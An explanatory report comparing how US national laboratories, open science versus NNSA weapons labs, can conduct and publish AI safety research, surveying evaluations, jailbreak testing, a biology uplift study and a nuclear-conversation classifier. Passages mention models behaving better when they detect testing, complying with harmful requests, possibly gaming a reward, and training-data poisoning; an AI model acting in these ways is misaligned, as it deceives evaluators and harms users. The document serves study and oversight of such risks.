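People who hold security clearances face another restriction. Under the Energy Department's "no comment" policy, they may not tell uncleared people whether a claim about nuclear weapons that has appeared online or in a book is accurate, technically sound or classified. Some of these claims may be both accurate and classified, and an expert who confirmed one would show foreign governments which of many conflicting claims to believe.

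The rule applies to people with clearances wherever they work, so it would bind a cleared scientist at Oak Ridge or Berkeley as well as one at Los Alamos. EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, states in its training material that the policy covers cleared employees, contractors and subcontractors. According to Sinkula, review is required even for an unclassified document that uses published information about a classified subject.

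The policy creates an unusual problem for AI research. A model trained on public text might repeat a claim that happens to be secret. If a published paper reported that a cleared expert had graded the answer correct, it would confirm the secret. Publishing a set of questions and answers with a perfect score would confirm every answer. Even an overall score could reveal something if the test was short enough.

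The Department of Energy's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process* adds a separate check for anyone who has ever had access to classified intelligence through the department, even if that access has ended. A former intelligence analyst who moved to Berkeley to study AI could therefore need another review for a paper that touched on that earlier work.

### The open-weight model study

Either laboratory should be able to publish the interpretability paper, because nothing in it is secret or proprietary. At Los Alamos, a classification reviewer would probably confirm this quickly, but the team would still need a manager's approval and an LA-UR number. At Berkeley, the team would need its division's approval.

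Other researchers need the code and data to check the result. Los Alamos has special requirements for releasing software and gives it a separate number, so the team would have to arrange the code's release separately from the paper's. Berkeley's staff would need to settle who owned the code and choose a licence. If the team built its analysis on software that Los Alamos developed for weapons work, it might be able to publish the paper but not the program, and outsiders would have to write their own version to test the finding.

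The Los Alamos process could be most inconvenient after the team submits its paper. Machine-learning conferences often give authors about a week to answer reviewers, sometimes in public and with new experiments. At Los Alamos, new technical results in a public reply would generally need their own release review, so the team could ask its classifier in advance to be available that week. Berkeley authors could probably reply after consulting their co-authors.

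### The closed model study

If an Office of Science laboratory and an NNSA weapons laboratory both used an ordinary customer account to find that a company's model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, they could probably publish similar papers. If the company had supplied the model's parameters or an unreleased version, the confidentiality agreement would affect what they could publish more than the kind of laboratory would.

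Los Alamos would still have extra work to do. The 1995 rules required a full review of papers that contained company-proprietary information or came from a cooperative research agreement. If the team had used OpenAI's models on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that now runs on a classified network, reviewers would also have to check the results before anyone moved them to an unclassified computer. Because a log of a model's answers can run to millions of words, the team might have to release only a summary and a small sample, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the model had behaved differently.

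Berkeley would be less likely to have such close access. Its researchers could publish a complete record of prompts and answers, but they might only be able to guess what had happened inside the model.

### The weapons-knowledge test

The two laboratories differ most on tests of whether a model gives out dangerous nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources.

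At Los Alamos, cleared specialists would run the test on a classified system, and the questions, answers and individual grades might stay there. Reviewers would have to consider the test as a whole, since questions that are harmless individually could together show which problems a weapons designer needs to solve. The team might get an LA-UR number for a paper that described its general method and gave a broad result, such as whether the model was more useful than a search engine. If even that revealed too much, the findings would go into a classified or controlled report for officials and perhaps cleared staff at the company.

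Berkeley's staff could test only what they could safely take from published, unrestricted science. They could explain their method fully and share the less sensitive questions with other researchers. But they could not ask a cleared colleague whether a surprising answer was right, and they would have to stop and call in security staff if they suspected the model had produced something classified. Their paper could measure a model's grasp of ordinary nuclear physics without establishing whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

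The gap in what both laboratories could publish would be narrower for chemical and biological tests, which rely more on published science, so the two could probably clear similar papers.

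## Who decides what the laboratories work on

Managers decide whether the laboratory should do a study long before release reviewers see it, which happens only after a team has written it up. Those managers answer to a contractor that wants to keep its contract, and the Energy Department steers the contractor with plans, annual grades and fees. The department uses similar tools at both kinds of laboratory, but the NNSA attaches much more money to them.

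### The chain of command

The Office of Science reports to an under secretary for science, who reports to the Energy Secretary. It has a site office at each of its laboratories, where federal employees administer the contract and oversee safety, security and spending. The laboratory's director works for the contractor, so the site office does not manage individual scientists, but it can tell the contractor that a project is unsafe or falls outside the contract.

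The administrator who heads the NNSA is also the department's under secretary for nuclear security. The NNSA's field offices do much the same job as the site offices. But the weapons laboratories also have a powerful customer outside the department. On the Nuclear Weapons Council, senior defence officials and the administrator coordinate which warheads the armed forces need and when. A Livermore director who moved 50 AI specialists from warhead work to interpretability might have to explain any delay to the warheads to the Pentagon.

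Each year, the director of an Office of Science laboratory presents a plan to the office's leaders. The plan describes the laboratory's main scientific strengths and a few large initiatives it hopes to build. A laboratory that wanted to become a centre for AI safety would make its case in this plan. Approval brings no money by itself, but it makes later proposals easier to justify. The weapons laboratories have their own initiatives but must fit them around the NNSA's 25-year plan for the stockpile.

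### Keeping the contract

An operating contract usually starts with a term of about five years. The department can extend it, sometimes for decades, if the contractor does well, or invite other organisations to compete for it if the contractor does badly.

The penalties for contractors can be severe. In February 2014 a drum of waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radiation. The NNSA paid the laboratory's contractor, Los Alamos National Security, about $6 million of a possible $63 million in fees for that year. The contractor later lost the contract, and Triad took over in 2018. The department also put the contract for Fermilab, an Office of Science laboratory, up for competition after giving the laboratory poor marks for managing large projects. A reorganised team that still included the University of Chicago won it and took over in January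 2025.

Neither contractor got into trouble over a research finding, so directors can reasonably conclude that they are more likely to lose the contract over an accident or a badly run construction project than over a missed opportunity in AI safety. A small safety project could therefore get little attention even if nobody objected to it, while a leak of a company's model parameters would get immediate attention.

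### Two report cards

Both agencies grade their contractors every year and pay them a fee that depends partly on the grade. The fee rewards the contractor for running the laboratory and is separate from the research budget. The table compares the usual form of the evaluations at Berkeley and Los Alamos and gives approximate fees.

| | Berkeley | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Who grades it | Office of Science | NNSA |
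| Mission goals | Scientific results, research facilities, management of research | Nuclear weapons, global nuclear security, science and technology |
| Other goals | Leadership, safety, business systems, buildings, security | Operations and infrastructure, leadership |
| Scale | Letter grades, with B+ for meeting expectations | Five ratings, from "unsatisfactory" to "excellent" |
| Share of the fee for a middling result | About 91% for a B+ in science | 51% to 75% for "good" |
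| Largest possible fee | About $5 million a year | About $50 million a year when Triad's contract began |

The University of California would lose about three percentage points of its fee, or roughly $150,000, if its science grade fell from an A– to a B+. At Los Alamos, Triad would lose $1.5 million for every $10 million that depended on the evaluation if its rating fell from the top of "very good" (90%) to the top of "good" (75%).

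The safety team's $667,000 a year is about 0.06% of Berkeley's spending, too little to change a grade by itself. The team would be most likely to raise the laboratory's score by making an important discovery, since Berkeley's evaluation weights scientific results heavily. At Los Alamos, the same discovery would count under science and technology, but it could not make up for a late warhead component. Neither evaluation has a separate goal for publishing unwelcome results. If a finding embarrassed the department, officials could lower the laboratory's leadership grade without mentioning the paper, though they would have to give other reasons for the grade.

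### The NNSA's separate authority

When Congress created the NNSA, it let the Secretary of Energy direct the agency's work but barred other department officials outside the agency from doing so. The same limit covers contractors' employees when they do NNSA work. The NNSA administrator can also adopt policies that differ from the rest of the department's unless the Secretary disapproves.

If the Office of Science required its laboratories to publish all AI safety results within a year, the rule could bind Berkeley once it was in the laboratory's contract, but it would not bind Livermore. If the Secretary extended the rule to the whole department, the NNSA administrator could still propose a different policy for the weapons laboratories. The Office of Science would have the most influence over a Livermore study if it funded the work, because it could make publication a condition of the funding.

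Department-wide directives normally reach both kinds of laboratory through their contracts. The Department of Energy announced in August 2026 that it had rewritten a set of directives for its laboratories, plants and sites to give scientists more time for research (*Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*). According to the announcement, Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the National Academies had complained of needless complexity for more than three decades. The department also promised to keep strong protections for workers, the public and the nuclear security enterprise.

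Simpler directives would help a two-person team, which has little time for paperwork. But the directives govern day-to-day operations, so simplifying them would not give scientists more say over what the laboratory studies.

### What the rules mean by independence

All of the laboratories except the National Energy Technology Laboratory are federally funded research and development centres. Agencies sponsor such centres to meet long-term needs that neither the agencies' own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The centres have access to sensitive government and company data that most contractors do not. In return, the Federal Acquisition Regulation has long required them to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence". They must also avoid organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose their affairs to their sponsoring agency.

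This rule gives a laboratory a good reason to refuse when a company tries to shape a safety test. A laboratory that relies on an AI company for free tokens, hardware and future partnerships would have at least an apparent conflict of interest when judging that company's model. The department could reduce this conflict by funding the test or by asking a laboratory without such ties to repeat it.

The rule offers less protection against the government. It gives scientists no right to publish over their sponsor's objections, and the duty of full disclosure means officials can learn of an awkward result before the public does. These terms apply equally to Berkeley and Los Alamos, but the NNSA both sponsors the weapons laboratories and expects to use AI in its own weapons programmes, so it has a direct interest in the results of any study of that AI.

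### The Genesis Mission's chain of command

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), President Trump's executive order of 24 November, gave all 17 laboratories a common AI programme. The order makes the Energy Secretary responsible for the mission within the department and gives general leadership to the president's science adviser. The Secretary may appoint a senior political official to run it day to day, and that job went to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (Nuclear News, 2026) identifies him as the mission's lead.

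Gil can direct the Office of Science, but under the NNSA's statute he cannot give orders to Livermore staff doing NNSA work. For that work, he needs the administrator's cooperation or the Secretary's backing. The executive order could not change this. LawAI, a law and AI think tank, points out that such an order can assign and coordinate work but cannot itself provide new money or legal authority.

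Laboratory staff still have considerable influence over how the mission works. Slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *About the Genesis Mission* show them leading five teams, which cover data, infrastructure, models, the mission's scientific challenges, and partnerships. The data team prepares information from both the NNSA and the rest of the department. A Berkeley scientist on one of these teams might help choose the tools that Los Alamos uses, and vice versa.

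### A platform for science and security

The mission's central project is the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect the department's supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratory equipment. The order requires the Secretary to bring all department resources used for the mission into "a secure, unified platform". The platform must follow the rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply-chain security.

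People outside the government must meet "uniform and stringent" standards for handling data and using the computers, including export-control rules. The Secretary must also set "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for anyone who wants to use the mission's platform or "associated Federal research resources", a phrase that could include much of what the open laboratories now offer outsiders.

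Under a broad reading of the order, the department would treat the whole of a machine like Frontier as a Genesis resource, and a student with an INCITE award might have to pass the mission's vetting even if her project had nothing to do with Genesis. Under a narrower reading, the department would vet only people who used the mission's own models, data or computer time, and other users would follow the existing rules. The order permits the narrower reading and requires the Secretary to act consistently with existing law.

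The order does not make secrecy the default. Its list of data for the platform includes open scientific datasets, and the Secretary's annual report must cover publications and the participation of student researchers. But the Secretary does not have to report how often the mission's AI systems failed, or whether anyone outside the programme had tested them.

### What the challenges leave out

The order called for at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, and the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* set out 26 in February 2026. Eight depended mainly on the NNSA, including speeding up the design and production of nuclear weapons and digitising records of old nuclear tests. Most of the others concerned energy, materials, physics, biology or computing hardware.

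By July, other agencies had joined and the list had grown to 33 challenges. The new version, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, groups nine of them under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats". Six of the nine depend mainly on the NNSA. That is fewer than in February, partly because the department merged some of the earlier weapons challenges, as Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) also indicates. A new challenge on designing weapon components covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

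None of the challenges on either list is about AI safety or interpretability. The nearest is "Software Understanding for National Security", which proposes using AI to analyse ordinary programs and verify that they work safely and securely in all conditions, with the Department of Homeland Security in a leading role. It describes the country's dependence on "largely inscrutable third-party and legacy software". That phrase would also fit a commercial language model, and an interpretability team could argue that AI models are third-party software too, but reviewers would not have to accept that.

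Many of the challenges call for AI that experts can trust. The one on weapon components specifies "traceability and interpretability for design choices", so that engineers can see how the system reached a design. This requirement could support some useful research, but its purpose is to make a particular tool reliable enough to use. A team that wanted to know why language models deceive people would have to adapt its question to that tool.

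The wording of several challenges changed between February and July.

| Subject | February version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | AI computing, communications and a brief mention of national security | Adds radiation-resistant chips and faster certification of parts for the nuclear deterrent |
| Quantum technology | Systems "for Discovery" | Systems "for Discovery and Use", including navigation sensors, with help from the Defense Department |
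| Response to nuclear threats | Calls for "rigorous red-teaming" of the AI system | Omits red-teaming and adds semi-autonomous drones and robots |
| Detecting the spread of nuclear weapons | Calls for "continuous testing and red-teaming" | Mentions training and validation, but not red-teaming |

Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, appears in the February text but not in the July text. The omission may be only an editing choice, and teams could still do red-teaming. But it leaves safety researchers who want to join the mission with less to quote in a proposal.

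### Who won the first awards

The department chose its first large group of projects on 22 July 2026. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278, of which universities lead 168, laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Most of the projects are small. The first-phase awards were to be worth $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). The department can still withdraw an offer for any reason while it negotiates the terms.

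Los Alamos leads seven of the projects and Sandia six. Together they have 15% of the projects led by laboratories and 5% of the total. The titles in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026) cover these subjects:

- automated testing of nuclear fuel
- AI that writes code for scientific problems
- cracks in the Earth's upper crust
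- how long structural materials would last in a fusion reactor
- recovery of energy from underground
- an AI system for "deep co-design"
- water prediction using data on oceans and ice

Sandia Lab News' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects* (2026) describes five projects on materials for fusion reactors, mineral mapping during drilling, the flow of air and burning fuel, clouds, and underground water and heat. The sixth, Agent Bayes, is the closest to general AI research. It aims to build a system that helps scientists design experiments and weigh theories against evidence using Bayesian methods, which update the probability of a theory as new data arrive.

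None of the 13 projects is explicitly about weapons, and none is about AI safety. A few might produce methods that safety researchers could use. Agent Bayes will have to address how confident an AI system should be in its conclusions, and Sandia's project on flows includes estimates of the model's uncertainty. The Los Alamos coding project would train an AI system by rewarding it for measured results. Researchers could study whether such a system learned to score well without solving the problem, but the project's title does not mention such a study.

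Both laboratories say that first-phase teams must rigorously evaluate whether AI speeds up discovery or improves predictions. A team could therefore report that its AI system didn't help and still have done what it was paid to do. Reporting this might be harder for a team that also hoped to win one of the larger second-phase awards.

The Department of Energy added more projects in October, bringing the first-year total to 297. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, made through the Office of Science. MIT leads one on particle physics, and Berkeley Lab leads another to build AI that can design and run particle accelerators.

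### How far Genesis pulls open laboratories towards security work

The July and October awards do not suggest that weapons work is taking over the open laboratories. If anything, the 13 projects gave Los Alamos and Sandia more civilian science to do. But the awards probably understate how much security work the mission includes, because the NNSA can fund its weapons challenges from its own budget and does not need to put them through a public competition.

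Defense needs have a stronger influence on the challenges. By July, the Energy Department had included the needs of the nuclear deterrent in its challenge on microelectronics, a field in which Office of Science laboratories do a great deal of open research. The Defense Department was also becoming a major sponsor of Genesis. It expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the following year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). A chip designer at Argonne might stay in the same laboratory but find that the next sponsor wanted to restrict the results.

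Civilian agencies joined at the same time. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists new challenges on childhood cancer, chronic disease and data from space missions. These challenges could bring the open laboratories more health and science work, although medical records need their own strict protection.

The platform's security terms could affect open research more than any of the challenges. A laboratory can decline a weapons project, but it would struggle to avoid a platform that held the department's best models and much of its new computing power. If the department set one vetting standard for everyone, it would probably choose one that satisfied the NNSA. Separate levels of access would let the department keep strict rules for sensitive work and apply lighter ones to work such as a study of an open-weight model.

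The Department of Energy argues that the mission will widen access, and on its *Genesis Mission* website it promises to open parts of the platform to qualified researchers and companies. The July winners and their partners, which include 142 universities and 157 companies, will get supercomputer time, software for building AI agents, and models supplied by industry. Many of these groups could not have obtained all of that on their own. A university safety team that joined one of the projects might get deeper access to a commercial model than an ordinary customer has.

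That argument is strong for people who want to use AI in physics or medicine but weaker for people who want to study AI itself, because the department grants access to people who work on the problems it chooses. "Qualified" could come to mean acceptable to security officials as well as scientifically able.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 political dispute showed that the government could also affect which models researchers were able to study. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government more often gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile countries (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to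 shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's instruction in March. At a later hearing, the judge seemed to doubt that the government was responding to a real threat rather than punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Law360, *Judge Wary Of DOD Rationale For Anthropic Risk Label*). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

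It is unclear whether the dispute changed which models the Energy Department's laboratories could use, or whether the department treated the two kinds of laboratory differently. The dispute could have affected many staff, since Livermore had announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to about 10,000 people there. Anthropic had also signed a Genesis agreement with the department. The Genesis website names eight technology companies as collaborators, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. This is weak evidence of a break, because the website lists only some of the collaborators.

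The president's instruction applied equally to open and weapons laboratories, but the supply-chain label came from the Defense Department, so its effects would probably depend on who was paying for a project. Sandia would be much more exposed than Berkeley because it relies far more on Defense Department money. A Sandia team with a Pentagon contract might have to give up Claude while colleagues with an Office of Science grant kept it. Genesis could spread the effect, because the executive order requires the platform to meet supply-chain security standards and the Energy Department might decide that a labelled company did not meet them.

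In a separate order in June, officials told Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its best models, and the company suspended both (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). By 1 July the government had agreed to lift the controls, and Kelley and DiMolfetta expected users to regain access (2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

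At either kind of laboratory, a team testing Fable 5 through an ordinary customer account would have had to stop for more than two weeks. If Anthropic had instead kept the models running for Americans only, Berkeley would probably have been disrupted more than Los Alamos, because many more of Berkeley's users are foreign researchers. A team running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept working.

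## The AI safety research each kind of laboratory has done

Both kinds of laboratory have tested commercial AI models and published at least some of the results. Most of the projects below test whether scientists or government agencies can rely on a model or whether it could help someone cause harm, and few examine why a model behaves as it does.

### Testing models for scientific work

In *SciTrust 2.0*, Oak Ridge researchers Herron, Yin and Wang (2025) tested whether language models built for science were more trustworthy than general-purpose ones. They compared four science models with OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. One of the science models was Oak Ridge's own FORGE-L, which the laboratory trained on Frontier using more than 200 million scientific articles.

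The team measured truthfulness, resistance to altered questions, safety and ethics, using both existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and new ones. For one truthfulness test, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from scientific review articles, then criticised and rewrote them. Ten scientists rated samples and preferred the rewritten versions. For the ethics test, another OpenAI model wrote short research scenarios, and the models being tested had to classify each one as ethical or not.

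The table shows some of the safety and ethics results. The ethics scores are ranges because the test covered eight subjects, including animal testing and data privacy.

| Model | Hazardous biology questions answered correctly | Harmful requests about weapons or drugs that succeeded | Harmful requests about cybercrime that succeeded | Ethics scenarios judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (general) | 87% | 0% | 19% | 96–100% |
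| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (general) | 84% | 4% | 41% | 98–100% |
| Llama 4 Scout (general) | 82% | 14% | 53% | 98–100% |
| FORGE-L (science) | 27% | 70% | 17% | 42–52% |
| SciGLM (science) | 61% | 92% | 39% | 79–88% |
| Darwin 1.5 (science) | 43% | 14% | 6% | 52–68% |
| Galactica (science) | 63% | 56% | 17% | 42–55% |

Herron and colleagues concluded that the general-purpose models were more trustworthy overall and suggested that scientists might be better off using them. FORGE-L did no better than chance on the yes-or-no ethics questions.

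The safety results are more mixed. The commercial models scored highest on hazardous biology knowledge but usually refused to help with weapons. FORGE-L usually complied, but its score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its help might not have been very useful. Claude and Llama gave harmful help with cybercrime more often than FORGE-L did. Some of the percentages also rest on very few answers, such as Claude's 4% on weapons and drugs, which matches one success in 28 requests.

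The method could have favoured o4-mini because GPT-4o, from the same company, wrote the open-ended science questions and graded the answers. Two automatic detectors of false statements disagreed widely. One flagged 23% of Claude's chemistry answers and the other flagged 91%. To save money, the team ran most experiments only once on o4-mini and Claude, but four times on the other models. Oak Ridge released the code, so outsiders can investigate these problems. The paper credits Oak Ridge's computing centre and names no security agency as a sponsor.

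Argonne researchers Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick argue in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) that scientists need entirely different tests. They point out that common benchmarks test general knowledge, social stereotypes or familiar kinds of attack, so a model could pass them all and still recommend a dangerous laboratory procedure. Developers can also train a model to do well on a well-known benchmark without making it safer. This criticism partly applies to SciTrust, whose safety questions came from two existing benchmarks about deliberate misuse, not laboratory accidents.

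Familiar words can mean something different in science, where "bias" may refer to a flaw in the design of an experiment and "toxicity" to the effects of a drug. Chaturvedi and colleagues also cite a medical study in which corrupting 0.001% of the training data could make a model produce harmful content while it still passed standard medical exams. They found almost no benchmarks for some other threats, such as an attack that uses an AI agent to tie up a shared supercomputer.

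The researchers propose using a team of AI agents to write hostile test questions for each scientific field. They also outline three defences: continuous testing, a separate AI agent that checks messages between other agents, and controls on what enters and leaves the system. In a small demonstration covering chemistry, biology and infrastructure, commercial models gave some unsafe answers. The demonstration included too few examples to show how often this would happen, and one of the three models, GPT-3.5, was several years old. The researchers shortened the published prompts for safety reasons and offered the complete versions on request for verification.

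Pacific Northwest supported *CFDLLMBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models handle fluid dynamics, and cleared the paper for release. Berkeley's computing centre provided computer time, and the Office of Science's computing programme and Google also paid for some of the work. The benchmark measures ability, not safety, but it shows that the programme will pay for tests of language models when the subject is useful to scientists. A safety team could argue on the same grounds for a study of when such models give confident wrong answers.

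### Oak Ridge's security centre

Oak Ridge's largest public commitment in this field is the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER), which opened in 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security were partners from the start, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*. The centre's first four subjects were cyber security, biometrics (identifying people from physical features such as faces), analysing maps and satellite images for intelligence, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. GovCIO Media's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* also lists DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, as a partner.

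The launch announcement did not say how much each agency would contribute, but the agencies clearly expected to use the results. It promised federal partners greater assurance that the AI tools they adopted could withstand attacks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes current work on drones, "real-time battlefield assessments" and AI for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons.

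Much of this is AI security, which protects systems from people who want to misuse or sabotage them. AI safety also covers systems that behave badly when nobody is attacking them. The two overlap in the study of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The centre's Photon system searches for such weaknesses automatically and can try 60,000 prompts an hour on Frontier, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*.

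None of the 2026 INCITE projects was mainly about AI safety, but people studying the weaknesses of AI models have been able to use Frontier. Photon has used 1,920 of Frontier's processors (240 nodes) at once. A ten-hour run at that scale would take 2,400 node-hours, about the size of a typical grant of computing time from the computing centre's director.

Oak Ridge staff also write about the wider effects of AI on security. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) is about how AI agents could change conflict between attackers and defenders of computer systems. The paper is closer to security policy than to a test of a model, but anyone can read and dispute it.

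### Livermore's work on trust and attacks

Livermore has published a study similar to the interpretability project described at the start. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025) presents a defence against jailbreaks. A model that complies with a harmful request often starts by agreeing to help, and the defence targets the layers that produce those first words of agreement. A developer who knows which layers to change may be able to fix the weakness without retraining the whole model.

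Bhavya Kailkhura of Livermore was a co-author, and laboratory-directed research money paid for his part. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, also supported the project. Laboratory-directed money also supported Livermore's share of the recurrent-depth model, so the laboratory has used its own research budget for open work on language models more than once.

Kailkhura also co-authored, with many others, TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark that compared 16 language models on more than 30 datasets. According to Herron and colleagues' summary, more capable models tended to be more trustworthy and commercial models usually did better than open ones, but some models were too cautious. Oak Ridge later drew on TrustLLM to design SciTrust, so a Livermore scientist's open work has already helped researchers at an Office of Science laboratory.

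Livermore's newer Stormbreaker project tests AI for electricity companies. The Energy Department's office for cybersecurity and emergencies (CESER), which is separate from the NNSA, sponsors the project. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated setting where researchers can test language models and AI agents on the computers that control power equipment.

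Most benchmarks give every model the same questions. Stormbreaker can also change one part of the setting, such as the model's instructions or tools, to see how the model's behaviour changes. In another kind of test, researchers make a task steadily harder until the model fails. A power company could use these methods to find out whether an agent works well with one set of instructions but not another.

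The July 2026 announcement described how Stormbreaker worked and invited utilities, laboratories and others to request demonstrations or propose joint work. It did not include test results or name the models that had failed.

### The Los Alamos biology experiment

In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced that they would study whether AI could help people carry out biology experiments. A new group at the laboratory would lead the work. Los Alamos called it the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group, while OpenAI called it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group.

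Many earlier studies had tested whether a model could describe a procedure or help someone plan a biological attack. Researchers at Los Alamos wanted to know whether it could help a beginner do the practical work, which often depends on skills learned by experience. They chose a harmless task that takes about three days: getting a common laboratory bacterium to produce a substance the body uses to make insulin.

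In December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten laboratory employees with no experience of biological lab work and randomly divided them into two groups of five. One group could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other only the internet. Each participant had up to two attempts.

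| Result | With o1 and the internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one on the first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed day two on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The o1 group did better at every stage, but chance could easily explain the difference. Suppose the model made no difference and the same four people would have finished on their first attempt in either group. If the researchers had divided the ten people at random, at least three of those four would have landed in the o1 group about a quarter of the time:

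(50 + 5) ÷ 210 ≈ 26%

There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten people finish. In 50 of them, three of the four are in the o1 group, and in five, all four are. For the results after two attempts, the same method gives a 50% probability that chance would favour o1 at least as much.

The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the internet-only group more successful than it would have been without help. They called the experiment a pilot and said it was too small for statistically significant results.

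The team's observations of how people used the AI may be more useful than the scores. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found the voice and video distracting. The o1 model largely avoided the red-button mistake, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should focus on such details rather than statistical significance. They say that people vary too much in ability and motivation, and that developers can learn more by seeing exactly where an AI system helps or misleads a beginner. This would help in designing safeguards, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much it raises a beginner's chance of success, and only a larger experiment could establish that. The team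 suggests at least 100 people in the group using AI for a study of very determined attackers.

The team also proposes using the lessons from a few large experiments to design a test that developers could run quickly on new models. A quick test matters because laboratory experiments are slow. Seventeen months passed between the announcement and the paper, and by then OpenAI had released models newer than o1.

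Laboratory-directed research money and a Los Alamos fellowship paid for the study. OpenAI provided its models and technical advice, and has since listed its work with Los Alamos among its preparations for models with greater abilities in biology. All the authors worked at Los Alamos. They disclosed OpenAI's help, reported its models' mistakes and published every participant's results, so readers can check the totals.

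### A filter for nuclear conversations

The NNSA's work with Anthropic began in April 2024. For about a year, agency staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude models in a secure setting. They then helped the company build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and potentially dangerous ones. Axios reported the result on 21 August 2025 in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

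The NNSA could not share its classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, the agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could safely give the company. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then made up test conversations based on examples from the NNSA. The agency checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly, and Anthropic improved it.

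In early tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous examples and did not wrongly flag any harmless ones. Overall, it was right 96.2% of the time. Those figures also show how many of the examples were dangerous. The classifier got 3.8% of all the examples wrong, and every mistake was among the 5.2% of dangerous examples that it missed:

3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 examples. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were dangerous and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the dangerous ones. It is encouraging that the classifier flagged none of the harmless examples, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 81.

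Even a much smaller error rate would matter in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has a harmless reason. Suppose that 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. A person or another AI system would have to sort through the flagged conversations.

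Anthropic found false alarms when it used the classifier on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those discussions. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier was working well but did not give an error rate for real conversations.

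NNSA and Anthropic produced a safeguard that neither could easily have built alone, and found a way to test it without exposing secrets or private messages. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. However, its published summary of the results omitted the warning signs and the full set of examples, so independent researchers could not repeat the test.

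This work cannot be credited to the weapons laboratories alone, because Anthropic thanked the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories without naming individual laboratories, and some Office of Science laboratories also do nuclear security work for the NNSA.

### The TRAINS taskforce

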